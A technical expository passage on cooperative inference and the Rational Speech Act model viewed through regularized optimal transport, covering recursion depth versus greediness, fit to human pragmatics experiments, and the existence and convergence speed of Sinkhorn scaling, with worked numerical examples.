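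In *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) reached a related conclusion about the *Rational Speech Act* model of conversation, in which a speaker and a listener reason about each other much as the teacher and learner do. The speaker's utility is the log of the probability the listener assigns to the intended meaning, minus the cost of the utterance. The speaker picks each utterance with probability proportional to exp(α × utility), where α sets how strongly the speaker favours higher-utility utterances.

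Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that a round of reasoning never decreases the sum of two terms: the entropy of the speaker's choices given the meaning, and α times the expected utility. Expected utility alone can fall as reasoning deepens, contrary to a conjecture by other researchers. The speaker's step can lower it, though the listener's step never does. In a simulation with three meanings and three utterances, utility rose with depth at α = 1.2 and fell at α = 0.9.

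The behaviour changes at α = 1 because the speaker raises the listener's probabilities to the power α in every round, which raises the cross-product ratio to that power too. In Example A, the ratio starts at 6. If α is above 1, it grows without bound, and if α is below 1, it shrinks towards 1, where the data are uninformative. In the transport problem, λ acts only once, on a fixed set of costs. This is why Zaslavsky and colleagues remark that the transport account covers only a single round of their model unless α = 1.

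At α = 1, their result gives even less reason to call the fixed point "optimal". If utterance costs are zero and the listener applies Bayes' rule, the sum that the agents increase reduces to the entropy of the data totals minus the entropy of the hypothesis prior. It does not depend on how much the data reveal about the hypothesis. All three plans in the table above score zero. The literal teacher in Example A, who uses d1 60% of the time overall, scores −0.02, so the entire gain from mutual reasoning comes from using the two data equally often. The agents reach the fixed point, rather than another plan with the same score, only because they started from M and preserved its cross-product ratio.

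### Fixed and free data totals

The result at λ = 1 therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the data totals are fixed. A comparison with *rate–distortion theory*, Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression, shows how heavily. The theory gives the fewest bits per symbol needed to describe a source within a given average error. Wang and colleagues point out that both it and regularized transport balance expected cost against mutual information. One reviewer felt that their discussion of this came "out of nowhere" and couldn't tell what purpose it served.

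Unlike the transport problem, a compression problem prescribes only the distribution of the source, so the designer is free to choose how often each output occurs, as Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022) note in *A Communication Optimal Transport Approach to the Computation of Rate Distortion Functions*. Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti (2023) proved in *On a Relation Between the Rate-Distortion Function and Optimal Transport* that the rate–distortion function is the best result of the regularized transport problem over all possible output distributions. Prescribing the output totals in advance can therefore never improve the result, and usually makes it worse.

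If the teacher in Example A can choose the data totals freely, with the literal learner's surprisal still as the cost and λ still at 1, the best teacher is the literal teacher, whose totals are 0.6 and 0.4. Expected surprisal plus mutual information is then 0.693, compared with 0.697 at the fixed point.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found the same thing for agents who reason about each other repeatedly. In their rate–distortion version of the model, the speaker weights each utterance by how often speakers currently use it, which can change from round to round. At α = 1 the process stops immediately. Suppose the robot in the block game starts from a literal person's choices. Three-quarters of all moves are then ambiguous, and the robot gives the tall shape a probability of 1/3 after seeing one, so someone who wants the tall shape gives the ambiguous move a weight of 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The unambiguous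 move gets the same weight, 1/4 × 1 = 1/4. This person therefore keeps using the two moves equally often, and the index stays at 2/3 instead of rising to 1.

Communication can still become perfect when the totals are free. If α is even slightly above 1, people who want the tall shape use the ambiguous move less each round, and the index again tends to 1. The agents improve without a quota for each move because they put more weight on being understood.

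Some settings do fix both totals. Shuchan Wang (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Equivalence of Entropic Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport*, considers a sender who encodes a long sequence of hypotheses into a message, which the receiver decodes into another sequence that must follow the receiver's own distribution. Wang proves that regularized transport gives the lowest average cost any code can achieve with a given number of bits per hypothesis.

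This gives "optimal" a precise meaning, but for a different task. The theorem covers very long sequences and a cost function set in advance, whereas a person in the block game makes one move to convey one shape. Shuchan Wang also declines to tie the result closely to rate–distortion theory, saying that the two define communication differently.

It is hard to see why the totals should be fixed in ordinary teaching and conversation. Zaslavsky and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding a word such as "friend", which fits every person the speaker might mean. At α = 0.5, where being understood matters little, the standard speaker uses all the available words almost equally often, even though this tells the listener very little, while the rate–distortion speaker says "friend" every time. The standard model rewards variety for its own sake, though it doesn't strictly fix how often speakers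 use each word. Later models of cooperative communication use unbalanced transport, which loosens the totals by penalizing departures from them.

Both versions fit the behavioural data about equally well so far. Zaslavsky and colleagues tested them against an online experiment in which people guessed which of three faces a speaker meant by a one-word description. The best-fitting standard model used one round of reasoning with α = 0.9, and its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.98. The best-fitting rate–distortion model used five rounds with α = 1.2, and the correlation was 0.97.

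## Stopping the recursion early and choosing more greedily

The two models that best fit the three-faces experiment differ in both *depth* and *greediness*. Depth is the number of rounds of reasoning, or how many times the agents normalize the table. Greediness, set by the exponent α, is how strongly they favour the better options. Either can make a teacher more precise, so the two are easy to confuse.

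*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) separates stopping early from choosing greedily by treating the Rational Speech Act model as an "anytime" algorithm, which gives a usable answer whenever it stops. Recursion depth can then represent how long a person thought, while a separate parameter represents how greedily they chose.

### What depth and greediness can each achieve

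In Example A, depth achieves almost nothing. It takes the index from 0.583 to 0.588, and further normalization cannot raise it because the cross-product ratio stays at 6. Greediness changes the ratio itself. The transport problem raises every entry of M to the power λ before scaling, so the ratio becomes 6^λ, and the probability of using d1 for h1 becomes

p = 6^(λ/2) / (1 + 6^(λ/2))

At λ = 2 this is 6/7, and the index is 37/49 ≈ 0.755. The index rises to 0.947 at λ = 4 and falls to 0.524 at λ = 1/2.

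In Example B, conversely, depth alone raises the index from 0.625 to 1. The entries are all 0 or 1, so raising them to a positive power changes nothing, and the index at convergence is 1 whether λ is 0.01 or 100.

As λ tends to 0, every non-zero entry of the table tends to 1. If M has no zeros, the plan tends to r(d) × c(h), so the teacher's choice no longer depends on the hypothesis and the learner learns nothing. With n equally likely hypotheses and n data, the index falls to 1/n. Zero entries stay zero however small λ is, so Wang and colleagues state this result only for tables without zeros.

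When λ is large, the plan for a square table with uniform priors concentrates on the *leading diagonals*, those with the largest product of entries (their Proposition 8). If another diagonal of M has half the leading product, raising the entries to the power λ reduces that ratio to 1/2^λ, and scaling preserves it. Entries of the scaled table never exceed 1, so the weaker diagonal's product is at most 1/2^λ, which shrinks to zero as λ grows. An entry that lies on no leading diagonal must also shrink to zero, because if it stayed above some positive number, it would lie on a weaker diagonal whose product did too.

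Because the cost is −log M, the diagonal with the largest product is the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. The greedy limit is therefore the exact optimal transport plan. If only one diagonal has the largest product, each datum comes to stand for one hypothesis and the index tends to 1. If several diagonals tie, some ambiguity remains at any λ. Greedier plans also magnify small differences between the two agents' tables.

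### Placing earlier models on the two scales

Wang and colleagues use depth and λ to sort earlier models. *Machine teaching* designs the best training set for a known learning algorithm, while *Bayesian teaching* samples good training sets. *Naive utility calculus* describes how people infer someone's goals from the costs that person accepts. In *pragmatic–pedagogic value alignment*, a person's actions show a robot what the person wants, and the robot interprets those actions and then acts.

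| Model | Normalizations | λ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical reasoning | Until convergence | Fitted to data | Probabilistic |
| Cooperative inference | Until convergence | 1 | Probabilistic |
| Bayesian teaching | 1 | 1 | Probabilistic |
| Machine teaching | 1 | None | Single best option |
| Naive utility calculus | 1 | 1 | Probabilistic |
| Rational Speech Acts | 1–2 | Fitted to data | Probabilistic |
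| Pragmatic–pedagogic value alignment | 1 | Fitted to data | Single best option |

The scheme is useful, but several of these models fit it only loosely. A model that stops after one step meets only one set of totals, so the teacher doesn't have to use each datum a fixed share of the time, and the effort of producing a datum again affects how often the teacher chooses it. If d2 in Example A takes ten times as much effort to produce as d1, a one-step speaker with α = 1 uses d2 only 18% of the time for h2 and 4% of the time for h1, while a fully recursive teacher still uses it half the time overall.

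Choosing the single best option is also different from scaling with a large λ. A three-by-three table, Example C, shows why:

| Example C | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| d2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| d3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

A literal learner gives h2 a probability of 0.46 after d1, 0.09 after d2 and 0.05 after d3, so a one-step teacher who always picks the best datum uses d1 for h2. The teacher also uses d1 for h1, so even a learner who knows this has to guess between the two, and the index is 2/3. Full scaling with a large λ brings the index close to 1, because the leading diagonal pairs h2 with d2 and leaves d1 for h1. Wang and colleagues raise the concern that when robots maximize and there are many hypotheses, several hypotheses may share the same best datum.

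*Understanding the Rational Speech Act model* (Yuan, Monroe and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which the speaker and listener keep only their k most likely options at each step. Smaller values of k generally raised accuracy, but k = 2 did better than k = 1. With k = 1, each agent quickly settles on a one-to-one code, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the speaker's and listener's codes often differ.

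Value alignment fits the scheme least well because the robot's final step is to choose its own action, the one with the highest expected reward for the person, and this isn't a normalization of the data–hypothesis table. The scheme also has no entry for unlimited depth with a single best message at every level, a combination that *Explaining vague language* (2024) uses.

### One exponent, or one at every level

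For pedagogical reasoning, Wang and colleagues set λ to 1 in their text, but their table lists it as fitted to data. If the exponent is not 1, the result depends on where in the calculation it is applied. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths put their exponent inside the equations that define the teacher and learner, so it acts in every round, as α does in the Rational Speech Act model, whereas λ acts only once.

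Each speaker level therefore raises the cross-product ratio to the power α again, and the normalizations in between leave it unchanged. If the literal listener's table has the ratio ρ, after k speaker levels the ratio is

ρ^(α^k)

compared with ρ^λ for transport after any number of steps. With α = 2, the ratio in Example A goes from 6 to 36, then to 1,296, then to about 1.7 million. The next table gives the index for each speaker paired with the listener who interprets that speaker by Bayes' rule.

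| Speaker levels in Example A | Exponent 2, once | Exponent 2, every level | Exponent 1/2, once | Exponent 1/2, every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.755 | 0.947 | 0.524 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 0.755 | 0.998 | 0.524 | 0.502 |
| Limit | 0.755 | 1 | 0.524 | 0.5 |

The one-step models have only one speaker level, so they fit the transport scheme with any exponent. Pedagogical reasoning, which runs to convergence, fits it only when the exponent is 1. Yuan and colleagues point out that the recursion is then Sinkhorn and Knopp's algorithm.

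Published convergence results agree with this calculation. Zaslavsky and colleagues consider square tables without zeros, with equally likely meanings and no utterance costs. They prove that uninformative tables maximize the recursion's objective when α is at most 1, and that one-to-one codes maximize it when α is at least 1. The ratio likewise shrinks to 1 when α is below 1 and grows without bound when α is above 1. At α = 1, both kinds of solution maximize the objective, and the ratio keeps its starting value.

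Their result identifies the best tables, but the recursion does not always reach one. In Example C with α = 2 at every level, the listener's belief in h2 after d2 falls from 0.087 to 0.065 and then to 0.035. In the limit, h1 and h2 share d1, and the index reaches only 2/3 even though a perfect code exists. Zaslavsky and colleagues note that a fixed point of the recursion is not necessarily the global maximum.

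Zeros also limit how uninformative a low exponent can make the message. In Example B with α = 1/2 at every level, the person who wants the tall shape ends up making the ambiguous move a third of the time, and the index settles at 0.75, whereas transport with λ = 1/2 reaches 1. In simulations by Zaslavsky and colleagues with a true-or-false vocabulary, speakers with α below 1 also could not become completely uninformative, but they communicated less well than speakers with a higher α.

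### When only one agent reasons

So far both agents have reasoned to matching depths. In Example B, a fully recursive agent can also meet a literal one:

| Teacher | Learner | Chance h1 is understood | Chance h2 is understood | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Fully recursive | Literal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Literal | Fully recursive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Fully recursive | Fully recursive | 1 | 1 | 1 |

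When only one agent reasons, the gain is 0.125, a third of the gain when both do. A teacher that recurses fully uses the same plan whatever the learner's depth, but the result still depends on that depth because a literal learner cannot tell what d1 means.

The two mixed pairs have the same index but fail differently. When only the person reasons, the robot in the block game is unsure after an ambiguous move. When only the robot reasons, half the people who want the tall shape put the block beside the stack, and the robot becomes wrongly certain that they want the low one.

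The index doesn't penalize this misplaced certainty. A robot that correctly models a literal person gives the low shape a probability of 2/3 after the ambiguous move, and scores 0.667. The overconfident robot scores 0.75, because the index is higher when all the belief is on the likelier answer. But the overconfident robot's average surprisal is infinite, because it sometimes gives the truth a probability of zero.

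### What a small set of human data can decide

Wang and colleagues compare one step of reasoning with full recursion in people, using data from Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013). That paper, *Knowledge and Implicature*, gives the example of a speaker who looks at three apples and says that some of them are red. Listeners usually infer that not all are red, because the speaker could have said "all". In the experiment, participants read short scenarios, such as one in which three letters arrive at a company whose letters "almost always" have checks inside. A speaker reported looking at one, two or all three letters and said that some had checks. Participants then divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks.

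This experiment had 50 participants, and a second one about number words had another 50. People bet less on three checks than on two when they believed that the speaker knew the contents of all three letters, but this difference disappeared when they believed that the speaker had only partial knowledge.

In Goodman and Stuhlmüller's model, a speaker reasons about a literal listener, and a listener interprets that speaker. They fitted two parameters to both experiments together, a base rate of 0.62 (the prior probability that each object has the property) and α = 3.4. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's average bets.

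Wang and colleagues keep those values for the one-step model and fit a base rate of 0.82 for full scaling. They report that any λ works, which is necessarily the case when every word is either true or false of each state. Both models predict that "some" suggests "not all". The paper compares the two models in a bar chart but gives no measure of fit.

The two base rates don't have quite the same role. If "none", "some" and "all" have equal data priors, full scaling at 0.82 leaves a listener who hears "some" with an 11% belief in three red apples, compared with less than 1% in the one-step model. Below a base rate of about 0.79, full scaling would reduce that belief to exactly zero, because speakers who see one or two red apples would fill the whole quota for "some". Under full scaling, the fitted base rate therefore has to compensate for the quota as well as describe what people expect of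 apples or letters. In its favour, 0.82 is closer to "almost always" than 0.62.

This comparison cannot show which model is better. It uses only the case in which the speaker has seen everything. In that case the bets must add up to $100 and "some" rules out zero, so the models have only two free numbers to explain. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's conditions with partial knowledge would be a harder test, but Wang and colleagues' model does not represent what the speaker has seen.

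Wang and colleagues also simulate number words, assuming that "two" literally means "at least two", which makes the table of words and numbers triangular. Full scaling gives every word its exact meaning and achieves an index of 1, while the one-step model scores 0.5. They consider full scaling more consistent with human behaviour, and people usually take "two" to mean exactly two when the speaker knows the exact number.

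However, the simulation sets λ to 1 for both models. The one-step index rises to 0.74 when λ is 3.4, the value Goodman and Stuhlmüller fitted to people's responses. In their second experiment, the exact reading disappeared when the speaker had seen only two objects and said that two had the property. People did not bet more on two than on three.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller conclude that limited recursion is psychologically realistic. Their model fits the data well with one level of recursion, which shows that one level can be enough for these data, but they did not fit deeper models for comparison.

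It may also be impossible to distinguish recursion depth from greediness in data of this kind. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) warns that the two can trade off, so that different combinations fit equally well. In Example B, a speaker with α = 2 who reasons for one round and a speaker with α = 1 who reasons for two rounds both use d1 for h2 a fifth of the time, and the listeners who interpret them have identical beliefs.

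Zaslavsky and colleagues reject this as a general account of α because α determines what the recursion optimizes. Example A supports them. At α = 1, no number of recursion steps gives more than 0.588, while α = 2 gives 0.754 in a single step. An experiment to separate the two settings should therefore use messages that fit their meanings to different degrees, rather than messages that are simply true or false.

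### How deeply people reason

Other evidence favours shallow reasoning. In the faces experiment, Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the models generally matched people's answers better over the first few rounds and then worse. People may also lose little accuracy by stopping early. Yuan and colleagues simulated up to 50 rounds at α = 1 on random true-or-false tables, 200 for each size. Average accuracy kept rising, but most of the gain came in the first few rounds, especially for large tables.

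People also adjust their interpretation to the speaker. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025) found that participants were more likely to take an ambiguous message literally when told it came from a four-year-old than when told it came from an adult.

In a follow-up from the same year, *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, Mayn, Duff and colleagues tested whether people do the calculation assumed in the models. They told participants that a simple program picks any true message at random. The message "green" could refer to a green square, for which it was the only available message, or to a green triangle, for which "triangle" was also available. If the program is equally likely to refer to either object, the square has a probability of 2/3, by the same calculation as for the literal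 person in the block game.

Of the 79 people in the analysis, at least 65% in each block of trials and each training condition gave answers close to 1/2. Only one person consistently answered about 2/3 in the first block, and only five did in the second. Listing all the true messages for each object, with feedback, did not help. Earlier experiments with the same kind of game found that most people favour the square when they think the speaker is rational.

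People may therefore be reacting to the speaker's intention without weighing how probable each message was. Every model beyond the literal listener combines the two, so none of them predicts this pattern. Participants may instead have assumed that objects with more available messages come up more often, which would make 1/2 the right answer, but Mayn and colleagues consider this unlikely.

People can share a well-developed code even if their reasoning in the moment is shallow. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that people use one to three steps of recursive reasoning in economic games. Yet when it compares human conventions with those of AI agents trained at five levels of recursion, the human values lie above all five levels in 16 of the 20 categories where the two differ. The paper suggests that this is because a community works out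 its conventions over years and then teaches them as simple rules. If so, the fixed point may be a better model of a settled convention than of one person's reasoning. The exact meaning of a number word such as "two" cannot be a fixed rule of this kind if it disappears when the speaker has seen only two of the three objects.

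## Existence, uniqueness and speed of convergence

The fixed point can describe a settled convention only if the agents' reasoning converges. It does in Examples A and B, though B takes far longer. With other priors or other patterns of zeros, there may be no transport plan with the required totals, and what the agents end up doing is then less obvious.

### Which tables have a plan

Sinkhorn and Knopp proved in 1967 that, for a square table M with uniform priors, the iteration converges to a single table whose rows and columns each sum to 1 if and only if M has at least one positive diagonal. According to *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling*, finite factors x_i and y_j that rescale M to this limit exist only under the stronger condition that every positive entry of M lies on a positive diagonal.

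Example B meets the first condition but not the second, because the only diagonal through the cell for d1 and h2 also contains the zero. In the limit, d1 stands for h1 and d2 for h2, so an exact rescaling would need x₁y₁ = 1, x₂y₂ = 1 and x₁y₂ = 0. The first two equations make the product of x₁y₂ and x₂y₁ equal to 1, so x₁y₂ can't be 0. The iteration approaches the limit only because some of the factors grow without bound. After k rounds, x₁y₂ has fallen to 1/(2k) and x₂y₁ has risen to 2k − 1, but this growth doesn't affect the scaled matrix because x₂y₁ multiplies the zero.

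For unequal priors, think of each hypothesis h as a source that supplies c(h) and each datum d as a tank that takes in r(d), with a pipe wherever M is positive. A plan exists if and only if every group of hypotheses has enough room:

total r of the data that fit at least one hypothesis in the group ≥ total c of the group

An exact rescaling needs slightly more. If the two sides are equal for some group, those data must fit no hypothesis outside it.

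In the block game with equal data priors, only placing the block beside the stack fits the low shape, so a plan exists only if the low shape's prior is at most 1/2. Below 1/2, an exact rescaling exists. At 1/2, the low shape takes all of that move's probability and leaves none for the tall shape, which the move also fits, so the plan exists only as a limit of rescalings. A table without zeros always has an exact rescaling, because the plan r(d) × c(h) is positive in every cell.

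With 30 hypotheses, there are over a billion groups to check. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto cited the difficulty of checking such criteria as one reason not to prescribe totals. However, standard algorithms for finding the maximum flow through a network can do this check in polynomial time when the priors are rational numbers.

The priors and the positions of the zeros determine which positive entries vanish in the limit. Guillaume Wang (2026), in *Sharp O(1/k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm via a local analysis*, shows that a cell keeps some probability exactly when at least one plan with the right totals puts probability in it. This is because the entropy term has infinite slope at zero, so moving a tiny amount of probability into an empty but usable cell always lowers the regularized cost. The sizes of the positive entries and λ don't affect which entries vanish. If d1 in Example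 B fitted h2 a million times better than it fits h1, a fully recursive teacher would still stop using d1 for h2.

### What happens when there is no plan

The agents act on L and T, which can converge even if the joint plan can't have the required totals. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto proved that L and T always converge when the priors are uniform. For any non-negative table, of any shape, with no empty row or column, plain row and column normalization converges to a *stable pair*, meaning a table L whose column normalization is T and a table T whose row normalization is L.

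Their proof first finds a stable pair that uses only positive cells of M by sorting the data and hypotheses into small groups, each with one datum and several hypotheses or one hypothesis and several data. They then extend the diagonal-product argument for square tables to a weighted product over the cells of any such pair, which shows that none of those cells can shrink to zero. The limit must therefore fill the largest set of positive cells that a stable pair can occupy, which they call the *maximal partial pattern*. Only one stable pair with that pattern is a rescaling of M's entries there.

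A small case shows why the other cells vanish. Suppose d1 fits only h1, while d2 fits h1, h2 and h3 equally well:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A literal learner who sees d2 gives h1 a probability of 1/3. This probability falls to 1/9, 1/21 and 1/45 in the next three rounds and converges to zero, because a teacher who means h1 can use d1 instead, while one who means h2 or h3 has to use d2. The limit has two blocks, one with d1 and h1 and the other with d2, h2 and h3.

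In general, if a block has u data and v hypotheses, each of its columns in L sums to u/v and each of its rows in T sums to v/u. A cell outside the blocks has its hypothesis in one block, with u/v = a, and its datum in another, with u/v = b. Near the limit, each full cycle divides the cell's value by a and then by 1/b, which multiplies it by b/a. Here a is 1 and b is 1/2, so the unwanted belief roughly halves each cycle. If a equals b, the factor tends to 1 and the cell disappears much more slowly, as in Example B.

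Removing these cells beforehand doesn't change the limit. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto recommend removing them with a graph theory method that Dulmage and Mendelsohn published in 1958. In one of Wang et al.'s three-by-three tables, scaling takes infinitely many steps with these cells present and a single step without them.

### One plan, but many solutions to the Bayes equations

Because the regularized cost is strictly convex, there is never more than one best plan for given M, r and c.

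The two Bayes equations have many more solutions, because M doesn't appear in them. With two data, two hypotheses and uniform priors, setting both L and T to [[p, 1−p], [1−p, p]] solves the equations for every p from 0 to 1. M matters only as the place where the iteration starts, and its cross-product ratio ρ selects p:

| p | What d1 conveys | Cross-product ratio | Cooperative index |
|---|---|---|---|
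| 1 | h1, with certainty | Infinite | 1 |
| 0.710 | Probably h1 (Example A) | 6 | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.290 | Probably h2 (Example A with its rows swapped) | 1/6 | 0.588 |
| 0 | h2, with certainty | 0 | 1 |

Under the Bayes equations, agents in any of these five states, including the pair who communicate nothing, have no reason to revise their choices. If something shifts them from p = 0.71 to p = 0.72, further reasoning doesn't return them to 0.71, because 0.72 is also a solution.

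With n hypotheses and n data, each of the n! ways of pairing them one to one is a solution. Ten hypotheses and ten data allow 3,628,800 such pairings, each a perfect code, and mixtures of them are also solutions. A teacher and learner using different perfect codes could score as low as zero. Solving the equations therefore doesn't explain how two agents reach the same solution. In this theory, they do so by starting from the same table.

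Yang and colleagues describe cooperative inference as turning one common convention into a more effective one, without requiring the agents to agree on a code in advance. This description is fair in Example B, where a single shared zero is enough to produce a perfect code. But the agents need a convention to start from. If every entry of M is the same, the first normalization gives p = 1/2 and the agents stay there, even though two perfect codes also satisfy their equations. At λ = 1, agents who start from a two-by-two table without zeros never reach either code.

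### How quickly a table without zeros settles

For a table without zeros, the error eventually shrinks by about the same factor in every cycle of one row normalization and one column normalization. This is *geometric* convergence, which numerical analysts usually call "linear". In Example A, the belief in h1 after d1 starts 0.0434 below its limit, and the gap falls to 0.0074 after one more cycle and 0.0013 after two.

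In 1989 Franklin and Lorenz proved that the convergence is geometric from the first step. They measured the distance between two positive vectors x and y with *Hilbert's projective metric*:

d(x, y) = log [ max (x_i / y_i) / min (x_i / y_i) ]

This distance is zero whenever one vector is a multiple of the other, which suits scaling factors, since doubling every x_i and halving every y_j changes nothing. Each half-cycle computes new row factors from the column factors by multiplying them by M, taking reciprocals and multiplying by the prior r. (The other half-cycle does the same with columns and c.) Reciprocals leave Hilbert's distance between two vectors unchanged, and so does multiplying both vectors entry by entry by the same prior. Multiplying by a positive matrix shrinks the distance by at least the factor

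κ = (√θ − 1) / (√θ + 1)

where θ is the largest cross-product ratio of any two rows and two columns. A full cycle multiplies by M and by its transpose, so the distance shrinks by at least κ². In Example A, θ is 6, κ is 0.420 and κ² is 0.177.

*Computational Optimal Transport* uses this result to show that the mismatch between the current and required totals limits how far the iteration can be from the answer. Anyone running the iteration can therefore use the mismatch to decide when to stop.

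Knight showed in 2008 that, for square tables with uniform priors, the exact factor near the limit is s₂², where s₂ is the second-largest singular value of the limiting table B. The largest singular value is always 1. s₂ is the most that B can stretch a vector whose entries add up to zero, and such vectors describe the remaining imbalance between the totals. In Example A, B turns (1, −1) into (2p − 1) × (1, −1), so s₂ is 2p − 1 = 0.420 and the factor is again 0.177.

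The two factors agree for a two-by-two table because it has only one cross-product ratio. In larger tables, the bound from Hilbert's metric can be much too loose. For example, if there are ten hypotheses and each datum fits its own hypothesis four times as well as any other, the bound is κ² = 0.36, whereas Knight's factor is (3/13)² = 0.053. If one entry of a table shrinks towards zero while the rest stay fixed, κ tends to 1 and the bound stops being informative.

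### Clearer communication takes longer to settle

*On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* extends Knight's result to unequal priors and tables of any shape, as long as an exact rescaling exists. Rewritten in terms of L and T, the factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix

K(h, h′) = Σ T(d | h) L(h′ | d), summed over all data

Each entry is the probability that the learner infers h′ when the teacher means h. The diagonal entries are the probabilities that the learner infers what the teacher means, and their average is the cooperative index.

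This connects speed with success. The eigenvalues of K lie between 0 and 1, the largest is 1, and together they add up to the sum of the diagonal, n × CI. The second-largest is at least the average of those that remain, so

factor per cycle ≥ (n × CI − 1) / (n − 1)

With two hypotheses the two sides are equal. Agents who understand each other well must therefore converge slowly near the limit, provided the table has an exact rescaling and its non-zero cells are connected. In Example A, greediness shows how steep the trade-off is:

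| λ | Cooperative index | Factor per cycle | Cycles that cut the error a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.177 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.755 | 0.510 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.947 | 0.895 | 63 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.997 | About 2,240 |

A computer can run 2,240 cycles on a two-by-two table in almost no time, but nobody will complete that many if each cycle is a step of one person thinking about another.

### Why Example B is slow

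Let e be the learner's belief in h2 after d1 in Example B. Each full round turns e into e / (1 + 2e), which increases 1/e by 2, so e is 1/(2k) after k rounds. It takes 500 rounds to reach 0.001, while Example A gets within 0.001 of its limit in four. The mismatch in the totals drives each correction, and in Example B it is only about as large as the entry that still has to vanish, so the corrections weaken as the agents approach the limit.

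Guillaume Wang proved that whenever a plan exists, the total error in the row and column sums after k steps is at most a constant divided by k. Wang credits ChatGPT with the key ideas of the proof. Léger had proved a weaker bound of order 1/√k in 2021, and Wang's earlier result in 2026 had an extra factor of log k. The new rate is the best possible for tables in which a positive cell has to vanish, because *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* shows that their error can't shrink faster than 1/k.

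However, the constant can be large. It grows with λ times the range of the finite costs, and it also depends on how the blocks are linked. Wang shows that the probability left on the vanishing cells is at most ℓ/2 times the error in the totals, where ℓ is the number of links in the longest chain of blocks connected by these cells.

For a fixed pattern of zeros, whether convergence is slow can depend entirely on the priors. In the block game with equal data priors and a prior c on the low shape, the convergence factor is exactly c/(1 − c) if c is below 1/2. If c is above 1/2, no plan exists, but the agents' beliefs still converge, with factor (1 − c)/c.

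| Prior for the low shape | Plan with the required totals | Final belief in the low shape after the ambiguous move | Factor per cycle near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Exact rescaling | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| 0.45 | Exact rescaling | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | Only as a limit | 1 | None (the error is 1/(2k)) |
| 0.55 | None | 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | None | 1 | 0.43 |

Convergence is slow only at 1/2, the uniform prior that most of the early theory assumes, and is geometric on either side. At 0.7 the agents reach certainty quickly, and the trade-off between clarity and speed doesn't apply because no exact rescaling exists.

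### Bounds for the whole run

Knight's factor describes only the end of the process, and an iteration can spend a long time getting near its limit. Kun He's *Global Sinkhorn Convergence and Spectral Stability of Matrix Scaling*, from 2026, bounds the whole run for square tables with uniform priors. The number of normalizations needed to bring the total error in the row and column sums down to ε is

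O((D + log n + log(1/ε)) / g)

Here g = 1 − s₂² is the gap between Knight's factor and 1, and D measures how far M is from its limit. After the rows of M are normalized, row and column factors rescale the result to B. These factors are not unique, since multiplying all the row factors by a constant and dividing all the column factors by it gives the same B. Each choice of factors has a largest logarithm in absolute value, and D is the smallest such value over all choices.

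In the proof, He constructs a quantity that measures how far the scaling factors are from their final values and shows that every full cycle multiplies it by at most (1 + s₂⁴)/2. D determines how large the quantity can be at the start.

In Example A, D is about 0.10 and g is 0.82. With the explicit constants from He, reaching an error of 0.001 takes at most 48 cycles after the first row normalization, but it actually takes three. The bound is more useful for showing what the convergence time depends on than for predicting it. Example B has no finite factors, so the theorem doesn't apply.

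He also shows that the dependence on D is unavoidable. For every n divisible by 12, some table without zeros has a gap of exactly 1/2, but rescaling it changes some entry by a factor of more than 2ⁿ/3. D then grows in proportion to n, and reaching an error of 1/n² takes a number of steps proportional to n, which matches the upper bound. This settles the role of D when the gap is fixed, but leaves open whether the bound is the best possible in D, g, n and ε together.

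Two other papers published in 2026 give bounds of this kind. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling*, first posted in 2023, proves geometric convergence from the first cycle for any priors, whenever an exact rescaling exists and the non-zero cells are connected. A 1992 theorem by Luo and Tseng already implied geometric convergence but did not give the rate. The new rate depends on the table's *algebraic connectivity*, which is low when the data and hypotheses split into two groups with little linking them.

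The other paper, *Tight nonasymptotic local convergence of Sinkhorn–Knopp* by Gao, Qu, Ye and Udell, bounds the early and final phases separately. In He's comparison, its bound for the early phase is nD²/g⁴ cycles. For a table with a fixed gap and D proportional to log n, that gives about n log² n cycles, whereas He's bound gives about log n.

D and g both depend on B, which isn't known before running the iteration, so he gives a test that uses only M. The test normalizes the rows of M, then sets K to the largest column total divided by the smallest. Next it divides each column by the square root of its total and sets σ to the second-largest singular value of the result. If √K × σ is less than 1, an exact rescaling exists, and for a fixed K and a fixed margin below 1, D grows no faster than log n. Example A passes with a score of 0.45, while Example B, which has no exact rescaling, fails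 with a score of exactly 1.

### Large tables with many zeros

Real hypothesis spaces are large, and most data rule out most hypotheses, but the strongest guarantee of speed is for dense tables. In *Phase transition of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm*, Kun He (2025) defines a table's *density* γ as the smallest share, in any row or column, of entries above some fixed fraction of the table's largest entry. If γ is above 1/2, the iteration needs about log n + log(1/ε) steps. For every γ below 1/2, there is a table of that density that can be rescaled exactly but for which the iteration needs a number of steps proportional to n/ε.

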